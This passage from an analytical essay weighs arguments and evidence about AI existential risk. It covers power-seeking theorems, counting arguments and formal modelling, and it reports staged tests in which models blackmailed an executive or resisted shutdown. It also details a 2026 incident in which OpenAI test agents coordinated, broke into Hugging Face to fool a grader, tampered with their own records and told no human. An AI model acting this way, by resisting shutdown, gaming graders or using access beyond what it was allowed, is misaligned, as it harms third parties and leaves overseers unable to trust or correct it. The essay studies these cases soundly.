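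They are right that 5% in Carlsmith's table doesn't mean what 5% means in an insurer's table. But governments that ignore the numbers still have to decide what to do, and Carlsmith says our actions often amount to bets about the future even if we never write down a forecast. A minister doesn't have to treat Carlsmith's 5% as a fact, and can instead ask which policies would make sense across a wide range of estimates.

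### Does not knowing make us safe?

The economist Tyler Cowen wanted to stop arguing on these terms. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) says nobody at the start of the printing press really knew what it would change, and nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely, including the one where everybody dies. He also thinks long arguments about the future make people gloomy for a bad reason, which is that destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated world will hold together.

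This is a good reason to be careful with survival stories. Somebody in 1450 could easily have described how cheap printing might spread heresy and start wars, as it arguably did, but she couldn't have described modern science, copyright law or public libraries. Her failure to explain how society would cope would have been weak evidence that it wouldn't.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He asks us to imagine astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what the aliens wanted, and nobody would find that reassuring.

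Alexander then looks for a better argument in what Cowen wrote. One possibility is that new inventions have a good record: of perhaps a hundred major ones since farming began, none has killed us all. Alexander replies that, by his count, a more intelligent human species has succeeded another about a dozen times, and each time the newcomers wiped out their predecessors. The first record suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%, so somebody has to argue about which one resembles AI more closely. Another possible argument is that extinction is only one of many scenarios. But anyone can make that share smaller by inventing more scenarios, such as aliens coming to give us gingerbread, without making us any safer.

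Alexander estimates the risk at 33% and thinks Cowen should give a number too. He is right that ignorance isn't evidence of safety. But I he also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, which is a mistake. By that rule, someone who knew nothing about AI would give 50% each to its killing everyone, making everyone immortal and changing very little. At most one of these can happen, so their probabilities can't add up to 150%. The rule's result depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which was Alexander's own objection to counting scenarios. Ignorance therefore doesn't support a high number any more than a low one.

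Cowen also has an argument that doesn't commit the fallacy. He imagines someone asking whether we would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He replies that we can't stay on the ground, because the long calm that most Americans have known is ending with or without AI. If every option is uncertain, uncertainty can't be a reason to reject only one of them. Alexander replies mostly with a joke about how good American society is at stifling innovation. A more serious answer is that the options aren't equally uncertain. A country that builds AI more slowly still faces wars and epidemics, but people have survived those before. Cowen also supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it, which suggests he thinks something useful can be said about the danger.

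The exact probability matters more for some policies than for others. Suppose a rule that makes companies report dangerous incidents would remove a tenth of the risk. That lowers a 5% risk by half a percentage point and a 0.5% risk by a twentieth of one. With billions of lives at stake, a rule with few downsides may be worth having in either case, and people who disagree as much as Carlsmith and Soares could both vote for it. The worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would sacrifice far more, including whatever cures and inventions AI would have brought, so the case for it depends much more on whether the risk is closer to 1% or to 77%.

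## Formal models of catastrophe

Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% are personal judgements, and checking the arithmetic can't show which is closer to the truth. With a mathematical proof, anyone who accepts the assumptions has to accept the conclusion. Russell's coffee robot example was a step towards such a proof, but it showed only that seeking power is sometimes the best plan. Turner thought the argument on Facebook should have been about how often this happens, and he worked with several co-authors on a theorem that gives one answer.

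### Counting where a robot could end up

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied an agent whose reward depends on its situation. They asked which choices are best under most possible ways of assigning rewards.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off, or stay on and then settle permanently in either the kitchen or the garden. Each of these three endings has a reward, drawn independently from the same distribution. Each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is the better choice with probability 2/3. If the robot could settle in any of 999 places, staying on would be better 99.9% of the time.

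Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent can do from its current state, averaged over possible goals. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a robot that is off gets 1/2 on average. A robot that can choose the better of two rooms has more power because it averages 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three rooms averages 3/4.

The theorem also covers rewards that aren't random. Suppose being off is worth 10, the kitchen 3 and the garden 1, so the robot should switch itself off. These rewards can be assigned to the three endings in six ways, and four of them give the 10 to a room. Whatever the three rewards are, at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour switching off. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for any choice where the lasting outcomes of one option include a copy of those of the other. In the video game Pac-Man, for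 example, a player who turns left into a ghost dies, while one who turns right can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour turning right, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

Gaining power doesn't always help an agent. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which the choice that brings more power is best with probability 1/3, because it is usually a detour. Similarly, someone who wants milk from the corner shop has no reason to go to the central station, even though they would have more options there.

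### From the best plan to a trained system

The agent in the theorem has a finite number of situations it can be in, always knows which one it is in, and finds the best possible plan. In the result about avoiding shutdown, it also cares only about its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that real agents often can't see everything that matters and that trained systems rarely find the best plan. They wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They also didn't know when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power from others. For example, a robot that stays on so that it can sit in the garden keeps its options open without harming anybody.

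The word "most" also needs care, because counting the shuffles treats them all as equally likely. Turner and colleagues admit that some may be more likely than others in practice. For example, an owner who wants his robot off at night will deliberately give the 10 to being off rather than pick one of the six shuffles at random.

By 2023, Turner had become much more critical of the result. He added a note to his post about it, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do. In training, a reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, and the trained system needn't be trying to get more reward. A child whose parents praise her for sharing may grow up to enjoy sharing, rather than to plan how to get as much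 praise as possible.

His follow-up work no longer assumes that the agent finds the best plan. It covers agents that settle for a good enough outcome, and even agents that aim for the lowest score. For example, if the robot always picks the worst of the three endings, that ending is the kitchen or the garden with probability 2/3, so the robot stays on as often as one that picks the best. This is because each ending is equally likely to be the robot's target, and it has little to do with the robot's intelligence. To apply this to real AI, we would need a reason to think that training spreads goals out in a similar way. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises five challenges for this family of theorems.

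### Are most possible goals harmful?

A related argument is based on how many possible goals are harmful. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to AI, the argument is that very few possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence will probably have a harmful one. The orthogonality thesis states only that harmful goals are possible, so this argument, if it worked, would supply the missing reason to think they are likely.

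Carlsmith discussed a version of this argument in a report on AI scheming. A system that behaves well in training because it shares its makers' aims needs fairly specific goals, whereas a schemer can have almost any goal, since behaving well for now helps it get what it wants later. Because more goals lead to scheming, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered the counting argument with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network to add two numbers of up to four digits, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of rules that fit all 992 answers has about 430 million digits, and practically all of those rules give wrong answers for most of the other pairs. Networks trained on this problem nevertheless learn to add pairs outside their training data, whereas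 counting the rules would lead us to expect them to memorise their examples and fail on everything else.

Bad networks are possible. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that got nearly every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to such networks and still ended at a network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give all possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities, a problem shared by the 50% rule in Scott Alexander's argument with Cowen. A die lands on each face equally often because people make dice to do that, but nobody designed AI training to give each goal an equal chance. The argument needs a measure, a rule for how much weight each goal gets, that reflects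 how training works.

Carlsmith replied that counting is still reasonable when we know very little. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If every restaurant is equally likely, there is a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food, though Carlsmith claimed only that the probability should be "hefty". Suppose we then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have led us to guess that he went to the cinema, but Carlsmith didn't think this mistake should change our guess about the restaurant much.

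Similarly, he argued, the success of neural networks on new examples doesn't show that training avoids schemers. Critics would have to name something that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity is one candidate, but a schemer's goal could be simpler than the one its makers intended. Belrose and Pope had suggested another, arguing that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to switch from obeying to rebelling on a subtle cue. Carlsmith agreed that good evidence of this kind would matter far more than the count.

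Such evidence can easily outweigh a count, as the restaurant example shows. If Bob is fifty times as likely to choose any given Mexican restaurant as any given Chinese one, the chance that he ate Mexican food is 83%, even though there are ten times as many Chinese restaurants. So we can't infer from the number of harmful goals that training will probably produce one. The number supports at most a starting guess for someone who doesn't know what training favours, and even a little knowledge about that could reverse the guess.

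### What a useful model has to contain

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what a mathematical model would need to contain to be at all informative about the risk of human extinction from AI. They started from the weak version of what they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would end in human extinction. This version is weak because it covers only the extreme. It doesn't specify how much optimisation would be dangerous or whether any machine could manage it, so someone could accept it and still think that AI poses little risk. They don't take a position on whether the hypothesis is true.

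They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice is sure that her rocket will reach the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it is pointing at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model that can test Bob's argument must include the directions of the rocket and the Moon, let the Moon move, and give the length of the journey. A drawing with a fixed Moon can't test it, however accurate the drawing is otherwise.

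These features are necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate, so they are useful mainly for ruling models out. For example, a model could have all of them but treat the Moon as a point. The Moon is about 3,500 kilometres wide and moves about a kilometre per second. If we ignore gravity, a rocket aimed at where the Moon's centre is at launch will miss if the journey takes more than about half an hour. We can't work out that limit from a model that leaves out the Moon's width. Bob could also be right that the rocket will miss but wrong about why, so a model that refutes his argument doesn't prove that Alice will succeed.

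Kovarik and colleagues then treat the argument for their hypothesis in the same way. Each of its four premises yields a condition.

| Premise | What a model needs in order to test it |
|---|---|
| Any goal that people specify will be imperfect, because ideas such as "happy" and "alive" are hard to define in physical terms | People, harm and other things we care about can't be basic parts of the model with ready-made labels |
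| An imperfect goal gives the AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource | The AI can change or dismantle virtually anything |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment | Some outcomes represent human extinction |
| Restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful AI, because the world offers many ways around them | The model contains at least one of four such ways |

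Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the last premise with a robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot might get around this restriction in several ways, and the argument requires only one of them to work. It might persuade a person to act for it, which a model can represent only if it contains other agents who react flexibly. It might upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, so the model could allow copying. It might rub out the chalk, so the model must treat the restriction as part of the world the robot can affect. Or it might find a way to manipulate its overseer that nobody had thought of, so the model must contain something its designer didn't know about.

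They add two general conditions. The model's makers must have tried to represent reality at least somewhat accurately. For a rigorous proof, an outstanding team of experts must also be able to find a near-optimal strategy for each goal and show that it is near-optimal. A model that fails only this last condition could still be useful for experiments.

### A boat, a baby and the real world

In the boat-racing computer game Coast Runners, an AI that researchers rewarded for its score learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. This surprised people, so Kovarik and colleagues accept that the game contains, to a limited degree, something its designers hadn't foreseen. But no outcome in the game represents human extinction. A crash might count as the death of the captain, but that isn't enough, and the boat can't take the harbour apart for materials. The game is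 therefore a good example of Goodhart's law but can't be used to test whether an extreme version of that law would kill everyone.

The story of the robot fetching tea can be modelled on a grid of squares, one of them labelled "baby", and anyone can solve the model and check the answer. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for fetching the tea and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes four steps and crosses the baby's square, so it scores 6. Going around takes six steps and scores 4, so the robot takes the direct route. If the designer subtracts 5 points for entering the baby's square, the direct route scores 1 and the robot goes around.

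The repair works because the designer can attach the penalty to a square called "baby". That label removes the hard part of the real problem, which is getting a machine to recognise everything that counts as harm to a child. The model therefore fails the condition about ready-made labels, as would one with two actions named "help" and "harm". Renaming the square "humanity" would give the grid an outcome called extinction without making it a better model of real extinction.

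The model of a robot that could settle in the kitchen or the garden has the same limitation. In it, "off" is only a name for a state with nothing after it, and there are no people for the robot to overpower. The model can illustrate why an agent might avoid being off, but not what the agent would do to people who tried to switch it off.

The real world meets every condition except the one about finding the best strategies. It contains people whom no equation defines, almost everything in it can be taken apart, and everyone in it could die. But no team of experts could find a nearly optimal strategy for making as much money as possible, for example, let alone prove that it was nearly optimal. A perfect simulation of the world would fail the same condition.

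### Invisible to science?

Each condition tends to complicate a model, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all of them would be too complicated to solve. The alternative is to experiment, but that may require building more and more powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the hypothesis is true. They conclude that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible" to existing scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

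They suggest that it may be impossible to prove whether the danger is real. If so, the lack of a proof is not evidence either way. This answers the common objection that somebody would have proved the danger by now if it were real.

The condition about finding the best strategies may be stricter than necessary. We can prove that the quickest drive from London to Edinburgh doesn't go through Paris even if we don't know the quickest drive, because we only need one route that is quicker than every route through Paris. Similarly, someone could prove that the best plan for a certain goal kills everyone by showing that every plan that leaves anyone alive is worse than some plan that kills everyone. This would still be extremely hard in a realistic model, but it is easier than finding the best plan. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller took a similar shortcut when they compared two rates instead of working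 out everything that would happen in a burning atmosphere.

### Splitting the question into parts

Kovarik and colleagues also suggest a possible solution in a single sentence of their conclusion, which is to split the question about AI risk into independent parts and study each one with a manageable model. This works well for the rocket. Alice can use one model for where the Moon will be and another for how fast the rocket flies, because the rocket is far too light to affect the Moon's path.

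The premises about AI are harder to separate. A small error in a goal may be harmless in a weak system and disastrous in a powerful one. Whether a restriction holds depends partly on how much the AI gains by breaking it, and that depends on its goal. Someone who studied goals and restrictions separately could find that each was probably safe and overlook what happens when they fail together.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa and colleagues, 2024) shows what studying a part can achieve, although it wasn't a reply to Kovarik and colleagues. It looks at language models whose reward comes from human judgements. The model that estimates this reward is always somewhat wrong, so developers often add a penalty for behaving too differently from the original language model, hoping to stop the new one from exploiting the errors.

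Kwa and colleagues found that the result depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose a teacher marks 1,000 essays and is never wrong by more than two marks. The essay with the highest mark will probably be one of the best. But if a typing mistake gives one essay an extra 500 marks, that essay comes top however bad it is. Statisticians call errors heavy-tailed when very large ones are relatively common, and light-tailed when they are rare. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed, developers can make the best policies as useful as they like by relaxing the penalty. If the errors are heavy-tailed, then even with the penalty in place, a system can earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than the model it started from.

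This makes part of the premise about imperfect goals precise, and developers can use it to decide what to measure. But "catastrophic" in the title refers to a failure of the reward that leaves the system no more useful than before, not to human extinction.

Turner's theorem covers another part, the incentive to keep options open, and the off-switch game covers whether a machine will accept correction. These results are about different machines. Turner's agent finds the best plan for a goal that could be almost anything. The system in *Catastrophic Goodhart* starts as an ordinary language model and loses reward for moving away from that starting point, while the robot in the off-switch game already has the goal of serving its owner. Combining the results in one argument would require showing that a single realistic system satisfies the assumptions of all three. Otherwise "AI" would change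 its meaning within the argument, which is the fault Müller and Cannon complained of with "intelligence".

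## Real misbehaviour by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

People have to observe real AI systems to find out whether they have the properties that a proof about an imaginary agent assumes, and until recently there wasn't much to observe. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023), Rose Hadshar of the research group AI Impacts looked for evidence that AI systems will acquire the wrong goals and seek power to achieve them.

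She found plenty of evidence of specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally without achieving what people wanted. Most of the clear examples came from games, but some had harmed people. One healthcare program from 2019 estimated how ill patients were by predicting what their care would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients' care because they have worse access to it, so the program rated them as healthier than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

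Hadshar had much less evidence of inner alignment failures. In one demonstration, researchers trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to head for the corner rather than the cheese. There were few such cases, and none had hurt anybody. Researchers also couldn't look inside a system to check what goal it had learned, or whether it had one.

Hadshar knew of no public example of misaligned power-seeking. Some language models had given researchers answers about wanting to avoid being shut down, but a model may produce such answers only because its training text contains similar sentences. She judged the conceptual arguments, such as instrumental convergence, to be stronger than the observations. She interviewed six AI researchers who all worked on existential risk, none of them sceptics. Several said that observations were only a small part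 of why they worried. One gave perhaps 60% of the weight to conceptual arguments and 40% to examples, but admitted to making up the numbers.

One explanation Hadshar considered was that power-seeking might appear only in systems more capable or more goal-directed than anyone had built. Companies have since built agents that work towards a goal for days.

### Blackmail and shutdown in staged tests

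In June 2025, Anthropic published a study, *Agentic Misalignment*, in which researchers gave 16 models from several companies a role at an invented firm, with access to staff emails and the ability to send their own. In the best-known version, the model read emails showing that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately left it few ways to avoid shutdown other than blackmail. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

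When the researchers changed the conditions, some models still resorted to blackmail if they faced replacement but their goals didn't conflict with the firm's. Some also did so if the goals conflicted but nobody planned to replace them. With neither a threat nor a conflict, blackmail almost disappeared. In one test, telling the model not to endanger people or use their private lives as leverage cut the rate from 96% to 37%, a large drop, but 37% is still very high for an instruction that is easy to follow.

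Claude Opus 4 also resorted to blackmail more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real (55% of those runs) than when it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test (6.5%). A worried reader could be right to conclude that tests make models look safer than they are. A sceptic could also be right that the test shows little about ordinary work, because real offices rarely put a shutdown notice and evidence of an affair in the same inbox.

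Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI, ran a simpler test. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on. Palisade also tried stricter prompts. One told the model to allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished, and added that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, the stricter prompts mostly reduced the resistance but didn't end it. xAI's Grok 4 resisted more often, going from 93% of the time to 97%.

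Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a more reassuring result from the same set-up. The company's researchers read the reasoning of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

The two results are compatible because they concern different models. Confusion about priorities seems to explain what Gemini did, but it can't be the whole explanation for Grok 4, which resisted slightly more often when the prompt removed the confusion.

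None of this shows that a model has a general wish to survive, but the robot that fetched tea didn't need one to resist being switched off either. In the tests, some real models resisted being switched off so that they could finish a few maths problems. Google DeepMind's result suggests that better instructions could prevent this in models that get their goals from their instructions. They wouldn't help with a system that acquired its goal in training, because rewording a prompt wouldn't fix that goal.

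### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents misbehaved in a way nobody had scripted, during a test of how well its models could attack software. The test used a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

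Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. An agent with an impossible task could give up or look for a way to cheat, and OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Three outside investigators, two from METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood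 Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened.

The agents got into parts of the system running Hugging Face's public service and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". By OpenAI's count, the unsolved tasks made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with each other.

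### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But the agents believed that an automated grader would read the record of their actions and fail them for getting the flag by a forbidden route. Most of them seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. A month before these findings, at the end of July, Fortune (2026) had given the usual explanation at the time, which was that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. Wijk and colleagues found that this was mostly wrong.

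The agents broke into another company to get round a kind of grader that OpenAI hadn't set up. They could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

The investigators classified the reasons found in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
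| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators picked one main reason for each agent, which was the grader for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. These figures are rough, because Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and had no time to check its classifications carefully. They also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The messages, as well as the table, are evidence against the older explanation, because they show that the agents already had a way to produce the flags and so had less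 need to steal answers.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside what they were allowed to do. One noted this, added that its task was impossible and that its "peers" were doing it, and carried on. Another called the attack malicious and stayed out. A third suggested to the group that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. Almost none of them considered telling a human what was going on, and none did.

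Many agents also aimed to tamper with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small, successful trials of such tampering. Their reasoning was nearly always about fooling the automated grader. The investigators found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, even though people would have been reading the same records.

### Was this power-seeking?

Carlsmith defines power-seeking as active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power in ways its designers didn't intend, because of problems with its objectives. The agents tried to gain power in this sense. They collected access and login details that no single task required, and some wrote that they wanted to increase what the whole group could do. Access to other people's computers is a good example of an instrumental goal because it was useful to agents with many different tasks. Hadshar's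 statement that there was no public example of power-seeking is therefore out of date.

The evidence that the agents tried to maintain power is weaker. When Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. But OpenAI says agents were still getting into its own systems after that. The investigators' work stopped at 13 July, so they can't say what those agents were trying to do.

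Some agents were also willing to fail at their own tasks to help the group learn more about the grader. The group needed agents to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, and other agents pressed them to volunteer. One agent that still had a lot of time left wrote that giving up its own chance was "rational" because its score was probably already lost. A robot that cared only about making its own tea would have no reason to let itself be switched off so that other robots could make theirs.

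OpenAI suggests a more ordinary explanation for this teamwork. It trains its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to situations where nobody had provided the tool. The agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. If so, the agents that volunteered were partly helping whoever asked, as models are trained to do.

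### Human or alien?

Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize had an explanation for this kind of misbehaviour before it happened. In the essay that S.K. annotated, they discussed six kinds of evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares had offered for "alien drives" in AI, including the blackmail in Anthropic's tests, cheating on programming tasks, and chatbots that flattered their users or encouraged their delusions. They argued that all of this behaviour is human, because people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and a system that learns from human writing will sometimes do so too. They added that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

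They also concluded from this that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, superintelligent AIs with similar morals should be too. Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent.

S.K. replied that some of the behaviour isn't human, citing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed an obsession with spirals and got users to post messages about it. If the drives are human, S.K. said, making AI safe might be as hard as stopping Germans from supporting the Nazis would have been. S.K. added that a single superhuman person couldn't kill everyone, because that would take a large group that communicated well and shared a goal, and that AIs could form such a group much more easily.

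The Hugging Face incident supports the Mechanize reading in some ways. An agent that found the messages wrote "OH MY GOD!", and agents appealed to fairness and reminded each other of promises. Some agents would not use a misleading email even while carrying out a break-in, which is a very human kind of inconsistency.

But it is hard to imagine 700 people carrying out a crime that many of them recognised as wrong without one of them telling somebody. The agents may have had no easy way to reach a human, and some wrote that reporting wasn't their job. They were also nearly identical. In a human group, one person's conscience or fear can stop the others, but copies of a model mostly have the same scruples and lack the same ones. So S.K.'s point about groups was good, even though each agent may have been more like a person than a paperclip maximiser.

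The human text a model learns from may well have supplied the idea of cheating, but rewards during training made it a habit. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model, it found that the model had probed forbidden parts of its surroundings more and more often as training continued. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original anyway and copied it, and the training rewarded it for a perfect answer. The pattern is close to the drift that Salib and Goldstein feared in AI Frontiers a year earlier.

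### Lessons from the apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues question whether anyone should be talking about drives in AI. The ape researchers they discuss had the same problem of explaining the behaviour they observed. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim and at first thought Nim was making sentences. When he watched the films again, he saw that Nim was often copying signs his teacher had just made, so Terrace had misunderstood why Nim was signing.

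Staged tests of AI are open to the same mistake. When a researcher writes a story with a threat, a secret and no decent way out, the story itself is much of the reason the AI resorts to blackmail. The remedy is to change one thing at a time and see what happens. Anthropic did this by running a version with neither a threat nor a conflict. Google DeepMind did it by changing the prompt, which removed the main reason to talk about self-preservation.

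This criticism is weaker against the Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face would have had to clean up its servers after the break-in even if every agent had been an unthinking program. It applies much better to claims about the agents' motives, which the investigators inferred from what the agents wrote, usually with another model summarising it. An agent that ruined its own task for others could fairly be called altruistic, or it could just have been obeying a request.

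The circumstances were also unusual. OpenAI calls them an "outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, very long working times and messages from other agents came together by accident. That is a reason not to expect the same behaviour from a chatbot helping someone with a letter. But impossible tasks aren't rare outside laboratories, because any company that uses agents will sometimes ask them for something they can't do by permitted means.

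### Will the next version be better?

Someone can accept all of this and still see only a serious fault of the kind that engineers find and fix. Garfinkel and the Mechanize writers correctly expected smaller failures to come before a disaster. The remaining question is how well people use those failures as warnings.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. Agents began leaving each other notes in May. In late June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity made an internal service crash, and OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the weakness they had used and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents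 were exchanging messages again the next day. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The company then shut down the research model and others derived from it, and began checking its agents' written reasoning more thoroughly. It also measured how often a model attacks the systems around it during these tests, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

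That is good evidence that people can reduce this fault, but the number of agents matters too. Suppose one agent in ten would misbehave in a test, and the usual software cuts this to one in a thousand. In a run of 20,000 agents, 20 would still misbehave. At OpenAI, one agent's first message was enough to start the exchange that led to Hugging Face.

Fixing faults one by one may also lead training to favour cheating that people don't notice. OpenAI says it has corrected the vast majority of the cheating it has observed in training, but the cheating it doesn't observe still earns rewards. For now, the problem is easier to deal with because the agents wrote out their plans to deceive the grader in plain words, and anyone who read the plans could have stopped them. Fixing such faults depends on future models continuing to write out their plans.

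CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI regarded the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Stronger security would have contained the agents without changing what they were trying to do.

### How much should an incident change anyone's mind?

Each of these readings affects how strong the incident is as evidence. The usual way to work this out is with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

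odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

The part in brackets is called the likelihood ratio.

Someone might give a 10% probability to the claim that AI systems will one day try to seize control from humanity permanently. She thinks a break-in like the one at Hugging Face had a 40% chance of happening by now if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false, because badly supervised agents with impossible tasks might do such a thing anyway. The first chance is twice the second, so the break-in should double her odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of about 18%. The details shouldn't move her further, however shocking she finds them, unless they change one of those two estimates.

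Most of the disagreement is about the second chance, which is the chance that ordinary faults would produce such a break-in. If she put it at only 4%, the ratio would be 10 and her probability would rise to 53%. The Mechanize writers expect human-like systems to misbehave now and then, so they would put it higher, and the incident would change their probability very little.

The 700 agents that joined the attack are closer to one observation than to 700, because they were copies of two models reading the same messages, and over 90% of those already active in the exchange joined quickly once it began. Anthropic's blackmail tests add more evidence because they used other models and a different situation, but if the two cases share a cause, such as similar training, the tests are weaker evidence than a completely separate finding.

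The same rule shows why Hadshar's researchers could reasonably give little weight to the lack of examples in 2023. Suppose there was a 10% chance of a public example by then if the claim was true, and a 1% chance if it was false. Finding none multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91, which lowers a 10% probability that the claim is true to about 9%. Finding one would have multiplied the odds by 10. It is therefore consistent to treat an example as strong evidence for the claim and the lack of one as weak evidence against it. But the lack of examples becomes stronger evidence as systems improve. Someone who expects capable systems to seek power has to count it against her view if they keep failing to do so.

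The biggest limit on what an incident can show is that the claim has two premises. The first is that AI systems will pursue a good score well beyond what people permit, and the second is that such systems will go on to try to take control permanently. If someone gives the first premise a 60% probability, and the second 10% if the first is true, the probability of both is 6%.

Now the break-in happens. She thinks it is ten times as likely if the first premise is true as if it is false, so her odds on that premise rise from 1.5 to 15, and her probability from 60% to 94%. But suppose she also thinks that agents willing to break into Hugging Face for the sake of a score would have done it whether or not such systems will ever want permanent control. The second premise then stays at 10%, and the probability that both premises are true rises only from 6% to 9.4%. More incidents of the same kind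 could not raise it above 10%.

She doesn't have to treat the second premise that way. Agents that pass on their work to their successors and build up abilities for the group look a little more like something that could want lasting control than a program that drives a boat in circles does. But agents also gave up their own runs and hardly thought about hiding from people, which is slight evidence against this. Agents that kept access after their tasks were over, or deceived the people looking for them, would be stronger evidence that agents could want lasting control. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues didn't cover whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

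## Tests of which arguments persuade

People can use the odds rule to calculate how far a break-in should move their estimate, but few do so when they read the news. Researchers have started to measure what changes people's minds about AI risk. Their results can help a writer choose a text that readers will like or believe, but they can't show whether its argument is sound.

### What machine-learning researchers liked

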